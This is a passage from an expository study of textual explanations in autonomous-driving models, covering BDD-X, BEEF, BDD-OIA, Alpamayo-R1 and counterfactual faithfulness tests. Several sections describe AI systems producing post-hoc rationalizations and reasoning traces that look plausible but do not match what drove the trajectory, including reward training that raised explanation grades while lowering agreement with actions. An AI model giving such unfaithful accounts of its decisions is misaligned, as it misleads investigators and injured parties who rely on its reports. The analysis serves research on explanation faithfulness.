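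*Rationalization* (2017) treats explanation as a kind of translation. The researchers collected remarks from people performing a task, trained a network to turn a machine's states and actions into similar remarks, and measured how satisfying people found the results. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) applied written reasons to driving. They wanted explanations to be "introspective" as well as satisfying, meaning that they draw on the internal state of the network that controls the car.

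### The controller and the text generator

The system consists of a controller, which extends Kim and Canny's attention network, and a text generator. It works as follows:

1. The controller receives the four latest frames from a dashboard camera, along with measurements such as the car's speed.
2. Like the earlier network, it multiplies the data *xᵢ* from each location in the image (240 here) by an attention weight *αᵢ*. The results add up to one summary, *y* = Σ*ᵢ αᵢxᵢ*.
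3. From the summary and its memory of earlier moments, it predicts the car's acceleration and change of course.
4. The text generator receives those two predictions and a summary of the image for each moment in the clip. It weights the moments by their relevance to the next word and writes a sentence one word at a time.

The sentence has a description, such as "the car slows down", and an explanation, such as "because the light is red". The training examples came from BDD-X, a dataset of about 26,000 driving actions with reasons from paid annotators who watched the videos. *X-Blocks* (2026) still calls BDD-X a benchmark for the field.

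To train the controller, Kim and colleagues minimized

control loss = Σ*ₜ* [(*aₜ* − *âₜ*)² + (*cₜ* − *ĉₜ*)² + *λH*(*αₜ*)]

Here *aₜ* and *cₜ* are the human driver's acceleration and change of course at time *t*, and *âₜ* and *ĉₜ* are the controller's predictions. *H* is the entropy of the attention map, which is low when a few locations have most of the weight. A larger *λ* therefore makes the controller produce sparser maps, which are easier to read.

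### Strong and weak alignment

The generator can write a reason without using the parts of the image that the controller used. Kim and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this.

Under strong alignment, the generator has no attention map of its own and uses the controller's summaries. If the controller gives a pedestrian almost no weight, the generator receives almost no information about the pedestrian, so it has little basis for mentioning them.

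Under weak alignment, the generator has its own map, with weights *βₜᵢ*, and training penalizes it for differing from the controller's map:

alignment loss = *μ* Σ*ₜ* Σ*ᵢ αₜᵢ* (log *αₜᵢ* − log *βₜᵢ*)

The constant *μ* sets the strength of the penalty. The rest is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero if the maps are identical. Suppose an image has only three locations, a pedestrian, a traffic light and the road, and the controller gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the generator's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.03. If they are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, with most of the weight on the light, it is about 0.63. Because each difference is multiplied by *αₜᵢ*, the penalty is largest when the generator gives little weight to places where the controller's weight is high.

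The full training objective adds a term for the wording:

total loss = control loss + alignment loss − Σ*ₖ* log *p*(*oₖ*)

*p*(*oₖ*) is the probability the generator assigns to the *k*-th word of the annotator's sentence, given the video and the words before it. The term adds nothing when this probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Kim and colleagues trained the controller first, then froze it while they trained the generator, so learning to write reasons could not change how the controller drove. This is an advantage when explaining an existing system. But the wording term in the formula rewards the generator only for agreeing with the annotator, and no other term rewards it for naming the factor that changed the acceleration.

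Alignment narrows this gap but does not close it. Both networks may give most weight to the same patch of road, but the controller may respond to it as an obstacle while the generator writes that the road is clear. Kim and colleagues also left Kim and Canny's causal filter to future work, so some locations on the controller's map may have no effect on its output.

### What the judges approved

For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained an unaligned version whose generator had its own map and no alignment penalty. The generator still received the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. They call this version's output a rationalization. Three judges rated explanations for 250 randomly chosen video segments, and an explanation passed if at least two judges considered it correct. BLEU-4 and CIDEr in the table measure how much wording the explanations share with the annotators'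 sentences.

| Version | *λ* | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Explanations judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 0 | 6.5 | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 100 | 7.1 | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 100 | 7.3 | 69.5 | 66.0% |

The unaligned version produced 160 explanations that passed, strong alignment produced 156 and weak alignment produced 165. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

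The judges saw the explanations but not the controller's attention maps, so they could only rate whether a reason suited the driving. They approved of explanations tied to the controller about as often as those that were not, which means their approval does not measure faithfulness. In many clips the versions may have produced much the same sentence, since a red light is the obvious reason for stopping whatever information the generator has. A test limited to clips where the versions gave different explanations would have been more informative. In one such clip, the controller's attention was on a vehicle ahead. The aligned versions gave the reason that the car in front was moving slowly, while the unaligned version gave the reason that the car was turning right.

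The aligned versions have a clearer lead on the wording scores, but the best of them used a controller that penalised spread-out attention (*λ* = 100), and the unaligned version's controller had no such penalty. Weak alignment without the penalty scored 6.97 on BLEU-4, so sparser attention accounts for part of the gain. Kim and colleagues did not report an unaligned version with the sparser controller.

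Sparser attention also made the controller less accurate. The average acceleration error was 2.29 m/s² with no penalty, 2.68 at *λ* = 100 and 5.02 at *λ* = 1,000. Even the lowest error is more than half of the 4 m/s² of braking required in the RSS example. The researchers tested the controller only on recorded human driving, so these errors never affected a moving car. A company that applied the penalty to a controller in a real car would get a more readable map but worse control, and would have little reason, based on the judges' ratings, to expect better sentences.

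### An observer's reasons as the training target

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators' reasons are rationalizations, because the annotators were observers and not the drivers. They write that the real ground truth would be human explanations of what the controller "was thinking", which are currently impossible to obtain. They defend the data by arguing that visible evidence usually reveals why a person drove as they did. For example, an observer who sees a right-turn sign can infer why the driver turned right.

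That argument is reasonable for human drivers, but the generator is supposed to explain a controller. Suppose the human driver in a test clip stops for a red light, while the controller predicts the same stop because of a shadow on the road. The annotator writes "because the light is red". A generator would get full marks for repeating this and a low score for correctly reporting the shadow. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human reference answers to evaluate faithfulness because an explanation method has to work for a model's mistakes too, and reference answers favour what the model should have done.

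Annotators are also explaining an outcome they have already seen. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) examines the same concern in newer datasets, where a large model writes the reasons. Knowing the car's later path may help the model find the cause, or it may only make the path easier to justify. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats pursuing plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, since its purpose is to convince.

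One proposed remedy is to take the reasons from a system whose workings are known. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026), a rule-based planner produces a trajectory and a record of its active constraints, safety checks and scores. A program turns the record into text, and a neural network trains on the text and the trajectory. This makes the labels faithful to the planner, but researchers still need to test whether the network decides for the same reasons.

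### Reading reasons from the driving network's features

*Driving Behavior Explanation with Multi-level Fusion* (Ben-Younes, Zablocki and colleagues, 2020) ties the explanation to the driving network in a different way. Its explainer, BEEF, receives only values from inside the driving network and the trajectory the network predicts, not the camera images. It needs both because the trajectory alone does not identify a cause. A car brakes in much the same way for a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian.

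BEEF scores each possible reason with a formula that multiplies the two sources together:

score of reason *i* = *m*ᵀ*Tᵢv*

*m* is the list of predicted positions, *v* is a list of values from the middle of the driving network, and *Tᵢ* is a table of learned weights for reason *i*. Each weight multiplies the product of one trajectory coordinate and one internal value. "Stop for red light" can therefore score highly when values typical of red lights occur together with a stopping trajectory, but not when only one is present. Ben-Younes and colleagues found that the full tables made the driving worse by forcing the network to adapt its trajectories to the explanation task. They instead used a compressed form that first transforms *m* and *v* separately, which did not have this effect.

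They tested BEEF on 104 hours of human driving recorded by Honda, in which every frame has a label for the cause of the driver's behaviour. BEEF reached a mean average precision of 51.0 out of 100, against 48.4 for a simpler design that ignored the trajectory, and the driving error stayed at 1.33, the same as without an explainer. Performance varied a great deal between causes:

| Cause | BEEF's average precision |
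|---|---|
| Red light | 81.9 |
| Congestion | 80.4 |
| Sign | 63.4 |
| Crossing vehicle | 41.2 |
| Crossing pedestrian | 27.2 |
| Parked vehicle | 12.2 |

Ben-Younes and colleagues also had no labels for why their network drove as it did. They explicitly assumed that a network that learns to imitate a human driver makes its decisions for the same reasons as the human. This is plausible for most ordinary stops, but it is least likely to hold when the vehicle does something a competent human would not have done, which is usually why an investigation begins.

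An explanation based on a network's internal values can still be unfaithful. The researchers tried reading *v* from each of the driving network's five layers and kept the third, because it best reproduced the human labels. Later layers are closer to the decision, and information in the third may never reach it. BEEF could name a pedestrian as the cause based on information in the third layer, even if later layers didn't use that information to produce the trajectory.

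### Scores for shared wording

Researchers usually compare such systems by how closely their sentences match the annotators'. BLEU-4 calculates the proportions of single words and of two-, three- and four-word sequences in the generated sentence that also appear in the human one, then takes the geometric mean of the four. It also penalizes sentences that are too short. METEOR aligns matching words and accounts for their order, while CIDEr gives less weight to phrases that are common across the dataset.

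One of BEEF's results shows how misleading this can be. An annotator had written "because traffic is moving slowly", and BEEF wrote "because traffic is moving at a steady speed". Four of BEEF's eight words match, as do three of its seven pairs, two of its six triples and one of its five four-word sequences:

(4/8 × 3/7 × 2/6 × 1/5)^¼ ≈ 0.346

That score, 34.6 out of 100, was the highest among the 34 explanations that Ben-Younes and colleagues printed from randomly chosen videos. In another clip, the annotator wrote "for the red light" and BEEF generated "because the light is red". The two phrases mean the same thing, but BLEU-4 was zero because they have no two-word sequence in common. The incorrect explanation "because the light turned green" scored 18.4 on METEOR when the light had turned red, while "because the light ahead is red" scored only 16.1 when the annotator had mentioned a red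 light and a pedestrian. The researchers judged 29 of the 34 explanations correct, but only five of the 34 scored above zero on BLEU-4.

Ben-Younes and colleagues also scored a program that answers "because the light is red" for every clip in BDD-X. Its BLEU-4 score was 5.85, compared with 6.52 for Kim and colleagues' unaligned version, 7.28 for their best aligned version and 9.81 for BEEF. Its CIDEr score was 59.5, higher than the 53.4 of a video-captioning network trained on the same clips. Human-written reasons for the same action also overlap heavily. For 165 clips in which two annotators described the car's action identically, Kim and colleagues measured a CIDEr score of 201 between the two annotators' reasons. A reason taken from a different video with the same action still scored 137. A system can therefore get most of the score by knowing what the car did, without any information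 about why.

Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze (2023), in *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving*, ran a version of Kim and colleagues' strongly aligned model on SAX (Sense–Assess–eXplain), a dataset with better reasons and more uniform wording. SAX contains 9.5 hours of driving in London, with the driver explaining their actions aloud. Annotators used this commentary and their own judgement to label which road users had influenced the driver, and a program turned the labels into standard sentences such as "Car is stopping because pedestrian is crossing on ego's lane". These reasons are closer to the driver's actual thinking than those in BDD-X, but they still explain a human driver's actions, not the network's.

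The model's explanations scored 41.1 on BLEU with SAX and 0.33 with BDD-X. Kühn and colleagues suggest that SAX's live commentary may have helped. A simpler cause is SAX's small vocabulary. It has 34 words, compared with 1,300 in their BDD-X setup, so any two SAX sentences are likely to share many words. Kühn and colleagues read a selection of the model's SAX explanations and reported that none was perfect. The low-scoring ones mostly had acceptable grammar but the wrong meaning.

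Kühn and colleagues then trained the generator to predict each word's part of speech and penalized it for misplacing the markers that divide and end a sentence. This raised the BDD-X score from 0.33 to 2.53, which they present as a 7.7-fold improvement on the state of the art. The 0.33 came from their own reimplementation of Kim and colleagues' model, trained on the 70% of BDD-X they could obtain. Kim and colleagues had reported about 7 for the original. The two teams may have calculated the score differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable and give no evidence that the new model beats the original. Kühn and colleagues also say that BLEU and METEOR are limited for comparing meaning.

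Overlap scores are more useful for ranking whole systems. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study by the self-driving company Wayve, had people rate 17 models' answers about driving videos. It then compared the people's ranking of the models with the rankings from automatic scores, where a correlation of 1 means identical order. The overlap scores BLEU, CIDEr and METEOR had correlations of 0.84, 0.85 and 0.88, while a small network trained to judge answers had a correlation of 0.95. Outside driving, *CUS-QA* (2025) found that overlap scores agreed closely with human judgement for questions about text but much less for questions about images.

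Wayve's trained judge compares a model's answer with human answers and has no access to the video or the driving network. A better judge would measure agreement with people more accurately, but this would improve only the measurement of plausibility. Tests of faithfulness also have problems. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

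### Choosing from twenty-one reasons

A system can avoid the problem of wording its reasons by selecting them from a fixed list. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduces the BDD-OIA dataset, in which annotators marked which of four actions and 21 reasons applied to each busy street scene. The actions are moving forward, stopping or slowing, going left, and going right. The reasons include "traffic light is green" and "obstacle: person". Several actions and reasons can apply at once.

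Their network detects objects in the image, selects the ten most relevant to the decision and combines them with information about the whole scene. Its last layers then predict the actions and the reasons together. Training minimizes

total loss = action loss + *λ* × explanation loss

where each loss adds up the errors on the yes-or-no labels, and *λ* here sets how much the reasons count. With *λ* = 0, the F1 score for actions was 0.675. With *λ* = 1, it rose to 0.734. Xu and colleagues conclude that learning the reasons improves the decisions, because a network that learns "stop" together with "red light" doesn't have to discover the connection alone. The gains were largest for left turns and lane changes, which were rare in the data, and small for stopping, from 0.758 to 0.781. The test also used single images with labelled actions, so it does not show that a car would drive better. Still,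 it suggests that explanation labels can repay some of their cost even if nobody ever reads the explanations.

The reasons were much less accurate. Their F1 score was 0.422 overall and 0.208 when each of the 21 reasons counted equally, so the network did badly on uncommon ones. A network that Xu and colleagues trained to predict only the reasons, without actions, did nearly as well, scoring 0.418. This is possible because the original network outputs reasons and actions in parallel, and nothing makes the action depend on the reason listed beside it. In CW-Net, by contrast, the concept values feed into the choice of trajectory.

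Even when the action depends on the listed reasons, the list can be wrong. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) considers systems in which a network identifies concepts and fixed rules turn them into an action. If the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, the network can mistake a pedestrian for a red light and still stop correctly. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a simplified version of BDD-OIA in which a network reports a pedestrian whenever there is either a pedestrian or a red light. Every decision to stop is right, so training on actions alone never corrects the error. At a red light with no pedestrian, the car's log would wrongly report a pedestrian, even though that reported concept did trigger the stop.

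### Auditing sentences and lists

The main advantage of a fixed list is that auditors can count its entries. A regulator could ask for every stop in the past month that the system attributed to a person in the road, compare a sample with the video, and publish an error rate for that reason. BEEF's table of results by cause is already a small audit of this kind, and a company with those figures would know not to rely on "crossing pedestrian". With free text, someone first has to decide whether "because traffic is stopped" and "because the car in front has stopped" are the same reason. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that the list removes the ambiguity of text.

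Like CW-Net's vocabulary, a fixed list of reasons can't describe a cause it doesn't include. BDD-OIA has "obstacle: others" but no entry for a phantom obstacle. Xu and colleagues propose adding unusual causes as they come up, but the first accident from each new cause would still be logged under a wrong or vague reason.

Free text could describe such a cause, and Kim and colleagues' generator did write some sentences that weren't in its training data, but the models in this section make little use of that freedom. Eight of BEEF's 34 printed explanations were "because the road is clear", including one for a clip in which the annotator wrote that the car was avoiding another car. None of BEEF's explanations mentioned pedestrians or other people, although six of the annotators' reasons did. The imbalance in BDD-X probably contributes, since "light" occurs in its reasons more than nine times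 as often as "pedestrian". In effect, BEEF also chose from a short list of reasons, but nobody had written that list down or checked it for omissions.

Newer systems combine the two approaches. In *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the general-purpose model GPT-4V writes descriptions of the objects in each scene. The program then displays the description that contributed most to the action, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. This widens the vocabulary, but an auditor again has to sort the sentences before counting them.

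For most individual stops, a list with published error rates is better evidence than a fluent sentence without them. Neither is enough to establish why the vehicle stopped, because both kinds of model were trained on human-written reasons.

### The taxi's stop in a sentence

Suppose the taxi in the invented case used an end-to-end network with a text generator like Kim and colleagues'. The network responded to a dark patch of road as if it were a stopped car, but the passenger's screen read "The car is stopping because a pedestrian is crossing."

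The sentence is poor evidence of what the system registered, because a pedestrian was in view and the annotators' examples often connect pedestrians with stopping. The controller's attention map is more useful, but only if the company saved it. If most of the map's weight was on bare road and very little on the kerb, an investigator has grounds to doubt the sentence.

The record contains almost nothing about alternatives, because the controller predicts one acceleration and one change of course without generating other candidates. A network trained on BDD-OIA would do slightly better. It marks each of the four actions as possible or not and can list reasons why a lane change was ruled out, but it would not have compared hard braking with gentle braking, since both count as "stop/slow down".

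To find what made the controller brake, the investigator can edit the pedestrian out of the video and run both networks again. If the controller still brakes, the pedestrian was not necessary for the stop. If the explanation then changes to "because the light is red" when the light is green, the generator is producing a common reason for stopping rather than the controller's reason.

A passenger could easily read the sentence as saying that the stop was permitted, though it contains no information about that. Kim and colleagues asked their annotators to imagine being driving instructors and to justify what the drivers did, so the generator learned mostly from reasons that would excuse a manoeuvre. Annotators watching ordinary human driving would rarely have had reason to write "because the driver mistook a shadow for a car". The injured passenger would therefore receive an acceptable-sounding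 excuse for the stop, while the company kept the attention map that cast doubt on it.

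## Driving models that write their reasoning before they plan

In Kim and colleagues' system, the controller predicted the car's acceleration before the text generator produced its first word, so the explanation could not have affected the driving. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and produces text, called a reasoning trace, before it produces a trajectory. In the invented taxi case, the trace might be "Stop for the pedestrian stepping onto the crossing", followed by a trajectory that stops the taxi.

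A sentence that exists before the plan could have shaped it. Whether it did depends on the last factor in this formula:

p(text, trajectory | images) = p(text | images) × p(trajectory | images, text)

The first factor on the right is the probability of the text given the images, and the last is the probability of the trajectory given both. If changing the text never changes the last factor, the trajectory depends only on the images, and the taxi would have stopped even if its log had contained a different sentence or none. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes interpretability as a clear advantage of these models but lists aligning their written reasoning with vehicle control as an unsolved problem.

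### Four ways to connect the text to the plan

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each new token depends on the ones before it. AutoVLA first generates text, then generates tokens that stand for short pieces of movement, so the text is part of the context for each piece. Most VLAs produce their actions token by token, according to *dVLM-AD* (2025).

Other systems hand the trajectory to a separate part:

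| System | What produces the trajectory | How the text reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | The language model, token by token | As context for every trajectory token |
| Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 | A separate diffusion planner, which refines random numbers into a trajectory | As internal values, alongside those for the images |
| ORION | A separate planner | Only through one "planning token" that the language model produces |
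| OmniDrive | A planning head | Not at all |

If the taxi used OmniDrive's planning head and its log contained the sentence about the pedestrian, an investigator could tell from the design alone that the sentence did not cause the stop. The sentence and the trajectory might still agree, because both come from the same images. Xu and colleagues' network similarly output its reasons and actions in parallel.

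In ORION, the sentence could have affected the trajectory only through the information the planning token retained from it. The planner received that token as a list of numbers, so a log of the words alone would omit the planner's input. To test whether the sentence affected the trajectory, the investigator would have to change the sentence, regenerate the planning token and then generate a new trajectory.

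AutoVLA and Alpamayo can use the text directly when they produce the trajectory, so changing a sentence and rerunning the model is a fair test of that sentence's influence. But they can also use the images, and may learn to plan from those and ignore the text. In CW-Net, by contrast, the scores depended only on the concept values. Developers would find it hard to make a trajectory depend only on a sentence, because "nudge left around the cone" doesn't specify how many centimetres to move or how soon.

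*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 171 papers on reasoning in driving models. It places ORION among the systems that describe the scene before acting. It calls post-hoc rationalization the core risk of such descriptions, because a trace can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action. Tang and colleagues work for NVIDIA, whose Alpamayo model has a separate planner.

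### How Alpamayo-R1 produces a trajectory

NVIDIA introduced the system in November 2025 in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). It works as follows:

1. A vision encoder turns the camera images into tokens. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
2. The backbone, a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason, receives these tokens and the car's recent movement. NVIDIA had already trained it on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world.
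3. The backbone generates a short text called a Chain of Causation, usually a sentence or two, which gives a driving decision and its visible causes.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, generates 64 pairs of numbers, each an acceleration and a curvature for a tenth of a second.
5. A standard formula for vehicle motion turns the pairs into positions over about the next six seconds.

One trace describes the car as "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers". The decisions in the training texts come from a fixed list of seven for speed, such as "yield", and eight for steering, such as "lane change", but the causes can be anything relevant in the scene.

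The action expert begins with random numbers and corrects them in steps:

*a*(*t* + *δ*) = *a*(*t*) + *δ* × *v*(*a*(*t*), images, movement, text)

Here *a*(*t*) is the unfinished plan, *δ* is the step size and *v* is the correction that the action expert predicts. If the right acceleration is −4 m/s² and the random starting value is 1, the full correction is −5. With *δ* = 0.2, the value falls by 1 at each step and reaches −4 after five steps. The action expert learns to predict the correction from mixtures of recorded driving and random noise.

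The text is only one of the inputs to *v*, and the formula doesn't require it to affect the output. The random start also means that the same images can lead to different plans. To rerun the taxi's stop fairly, an investigator would need the original random numbers or many repeats.

### Rewarding agreement between words and movement

NVIDIA first trained the backbone to predict recorded trajectories, each written as 128 tokens. It then used 700,000 video segments to train the backbone to reproduce a written reason together with the trajectory. NVIDIA's researchers acknowledge that this supervised training doesn't stop a model from giving causes absent from the scene or contradicting itself. In one of their examples, the model wrote that the car should accelerate after a stop, but the trajectory stopped halfway and never resumed.

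They therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at the same scene and training favours those with above-average rewards. Each attempt has this weight:

weight of attempt *i* = exp(*β*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*)) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*β*(*rⱼ* − *r̄*))

*rᵢ* is the attempt's reward, *r̄* the average reward, and *β* controls how strongly training favours the best attempts. If four attempts earn 4, 3, 3 and 2 and *β* is 1, their weights are about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its supervised version.

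The reward has three parts. First, a large reasoning model grades the reasoning trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference trace and an image of the scene. Second, a program converts the trajectory into simple movements such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", then checks them against the behaviour described in the trace. The score for this part is 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise, including when the program can't interpret the trace. Third, the reward penalizes collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's trajectory.

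The researchers tried the rewards in different combinations:

| Training | Distance from human trajectory | Grade for the text | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With text reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With text and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With text, agreement and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

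Rewarding only the written reasoning raised its grade from 3.1 to 4.5, but its agreement with the trajectory fell from 0.62 to 0.53. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have preferred the model whose reasoning matched its driving less often. NVIDIA's researchers warn that optimizing for reasoning quality alone can produce fluent explanations that are disconnected from the actions.

The agreement reward corrects much of this, but it checks only the manoeuvre, not the cause. If the taxi brakes at a green light, "Stop for the pedestrian" and "Stop for the red light" can earn the same score. The text grade covers causes, but the reference trace is again an observer's reason for a human driver's action. A model could therefore earn every reward with a trace that gives a sensible cause and the right manoeuvre, even if something else in the image determined the trajectory. With all the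 rewards in use, text and trajectory still failed the agreement check about one time in six.

### Does the written reasoning improve the driving?

A company may have good reason to generate text even if the text explains the driving poorly. To measure the benefit, NVIDIA compared models that produced a trajectory alone, short movement labels and a trajectory, or written reasons and a trajectory. The error measure is based on average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points on the predicted trajectory and the human driver's. Each model made six predictions per scene and only the closest counted, so a model could score well even if the other five were poor.

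| Test | Trajectory only | With movement labels | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, small model, no route given | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m |
| Ordinary scenes, larger model, no route given | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m |
| Ordinary scenes, small model, route given | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m |
| Difficult scenes, small model, route given | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m |

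Written reasons gave the lowest error in every row. NVIDIA's headline 12% improvement comes from the difficult scenes, where the error fell by 12.6 centimetres. But movement labels, which contain no reasons, account for 6.6 of those centimetres. About half of the improvement may therefore come from choosing a manoeuvre before planning its details.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the text helps during training or during driving. Learning to write "construction barriers" may teach a network to recognize barriers, which would help it drive even if it wrote no text while driving. Xu and colleagues' results with reasons as training targets also suggest this. Alternatively, generating the text may give the model extra computation to use on a hard scene. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train a model with written reasons and then run it without them.

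The simulator results are weaker than the percentages make them look. In 75 difficult scenes, the model with written reasons left the road in 11% of cases, against 17% for the trajectory-only model. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which NVIDIA presents as a 25% reduction. But one percentage point of 75 scenes is less than one scene, and the margins of error were two to three points. When the researchers counted only close encounters that were the car's fault, the two models drove almost the same distance between incidents, 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres. The researchers also drove a test vehicle on city streets without human intervention, but did not report how far it drove.

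NVIDIA's researchers suggest another use for the text, which is to check it against the trajectory while the car is driving. If the text is "yield to the pedestrian" and the trajectory speeds up, something has gone wrong, whether or not the text influenced the plan. The vehicle could then slow down or switch to a backup planner, and the log would record the contradiction. This check would be less useful in the taxi case, where the sentence is plausible and agrees with the unnecessary stop.

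### The released models are not the one in the experiments

The reinforcement-learning results come from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The version NVIDIA released in December 2025, later renamed Alpamayo 1, has more than 10 billion. Its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), describes the training data without mentioning reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) presents reinforcement learning as a feature of the next version, Alpamayo 1.5. A product summary, NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), also lists it for that version but not the first.

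A user called dedarrow reports that the project's FAQ confirms that the first release had only supervised training. The user also describes tests in which the text called for nudging left past a parked car, but the trajectory curved right and caused a collision. Nobody appears to have verified those tests independently, but together with NVIDIA's documents they make it very likely that Alpamayo 1 never received the agreement reward. Experiments on that model therefore can't show how closely text and trajectory match in later models.

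The performance of the later models is harder to find out than it should be. The card for Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), repeats the paper's gains of 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in agreement, followed by a leftover drafting note: "TODO: update the number when have 10B model." It gives no agreement score for Alpamayo 1.5 itself. A regulator who relied on the 37% would be judging Alpamayo 1.5 by a measurement of a different and much smaller model.

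Comparisons of driving quality need similar care. The model cards give Alpamayo 1 a score of 0.73 and Alpamayo 1.5 a score of 0.81, both on 910 scenes in NVIDIA's simulator, where a higher score means a longer distance between incidents. The product summary from August 2026 gives 0.73 and 1.37. The 1.37 appears to come from a later version of the test, so comparing it with Alpamayo 1's old score makes the improvement look much larger. The summary also describes the paper's 35% reduction as a drop in close encounters, but the paper reports it for leaving the road.

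### Why developers want less text

Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to process a scene on a powerful NVIDIA graphics processor, just within the 100 milliseconds its researchers treat as the usual limit for driving. It spends 70 of those milliseconds generating about 40 tokens of reasoning, and the same system without text needs 29. At 40 kilometres an hour, a car would travel nearly 80 centimetres while the model generated its reasoning.

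Each token takes about 1.75 milliseconds, so a trace that also covered the van behind the taxi, or the gentler braking that the model might have chosen, would exceed the time limit. NVIDIA already saves time by using the action expert, which generates the trajectory in about 9 milliseconds, compared with 222 for generating it token by token. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) describes a model that saves time by predicting a group of actions in a single step.

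Some systems generate reasoning text only when a scene seems to need it. Tang and colleagues use one of these, AdaThinkDrive, as their example of compressed reasoning. Skipping the text saves time but leaves gaps in the log, and some of the missing entries may be for decisions that need explaining. For example, a green light and an empty crossing look easy, so if a taxi braked there for a phantom obstacle, the log might not contain a reason.

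Other developers replace the written reasoning with something closer to the driving task. Tang and colleagues point out that a rubbish bin and a stalled car are very different in language but call for the same avoiding manoeuvre. Some models therefore predict a future image of the scene or mark the relevant object with a box. People can still use these to see what the system registered. Other models reason in latent values, which people can't read. One of them, OneVL, scored 88.84 on a planning benchmark and took 4.46 seconds, while a version with written reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds.

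If such results hold up, developers will have little reason to keep generating text in the car. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most useful during training, after which a model can drive from shorter text or internal values. They argue that reasoning should be judged by its connection to the action, and that unreadable reasoning can still be valuable if it prevents collisions. This standard is sound for driving, but it would let a company remove the only part of the record that an injured passenger could read.

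### What the companies offer, and what runs in the car

NVIDIA promotes explanation as a main purpose of Alpamayo. It promises traces that explain why a vehicle makes specific decisions on its developer page, and calls those decisions "inspectable and auditable" in its product summary. But according to the same summary, the published models run in data centres, not in vehicles. Car makers are meant to train smaller models to copy the published models' outputs. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with these smaller models in late 2026 or early 2027.

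The newest teacher is Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights NVIDIA released in August 2026. It has 34 billion parameters and can use up to seven cameras. Alpamayo-R1 used two front cameras in its experiments, so it could not have seen the van approaching the taxi from behind. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* reports that the new model can also name its manoeuvre and draw boxes around objects. A box lets a reviewer check which pedestrian a sentence refers to. In NVIDIA's example code, however, an engineer gets the boxes by asking a question in a separate run, so they show what the model can locate but not necessarily what it used to plan.

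The larger model reduced the trajectory error only from 0.916 to 0.911 metres. It did worse than GPT-5.5 on NVIDIA's test of written reasoning, scoring 0.433 against 0.502. GPT-5.5 is a general-purpose model that NVIDIA did not train for driving, so a model evidently doesn't need to be able to drive to write good reasons for driving decisions.

Other companies have presented their work more as research. Wayve's LINGO-1 (2023) commented on driving. LINGO-2 (2024) produced both commentary and driving actions, and Wayve tested it on public roads. Waymo presented EMMA (2024) as research. The model is based on Google's Gemini, writes its trajectories as text and can describe its reasons before it does so.

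Suppose the taxi ran a small model that had learned from Alpamayo 2 Super and produced only trajectories. After the crash, the company could give the recording to Alpamayo 2 Super to generate a written reason. NVIDIA's mode for labelling recorded driving supplies the car's later path by default, so the larger model's input would already show that the taxi stopped. With a pedestrian visible on the kerb, it would probably give the pedestrian as the reason. The passenger would then receive a rationalization from a model that had not driven the taxi.

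## Whether the stated reasons move the car

A company could avoid that kind of rationalization by running a single model in the taxi that writes the reason before planning the stop. An investigator would still need to know whether the reason affected the plan. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by changing the text, or the scene it describes, and regenerating the trajectory.

### The logic of the tests

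Suppose the taxi's log contains the trace "Stop for the pedestrian stepping onto the crossing". An investigator can replace it with "Continue because the crossing is clear", keep the same images and generate a new trajectory. If the new trajectory still stops the taxi in the same place, the wording did not affect that stop. The investigator can also erase the pedestrian from the images, as with the earlier systems, and let the model write a new trace and plan again.

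A model can pass either of these tests and fail the other, because editing the explanation tests whether its text influences the driving, while erasing the pedestrian tests whether the object named in the explanation does.

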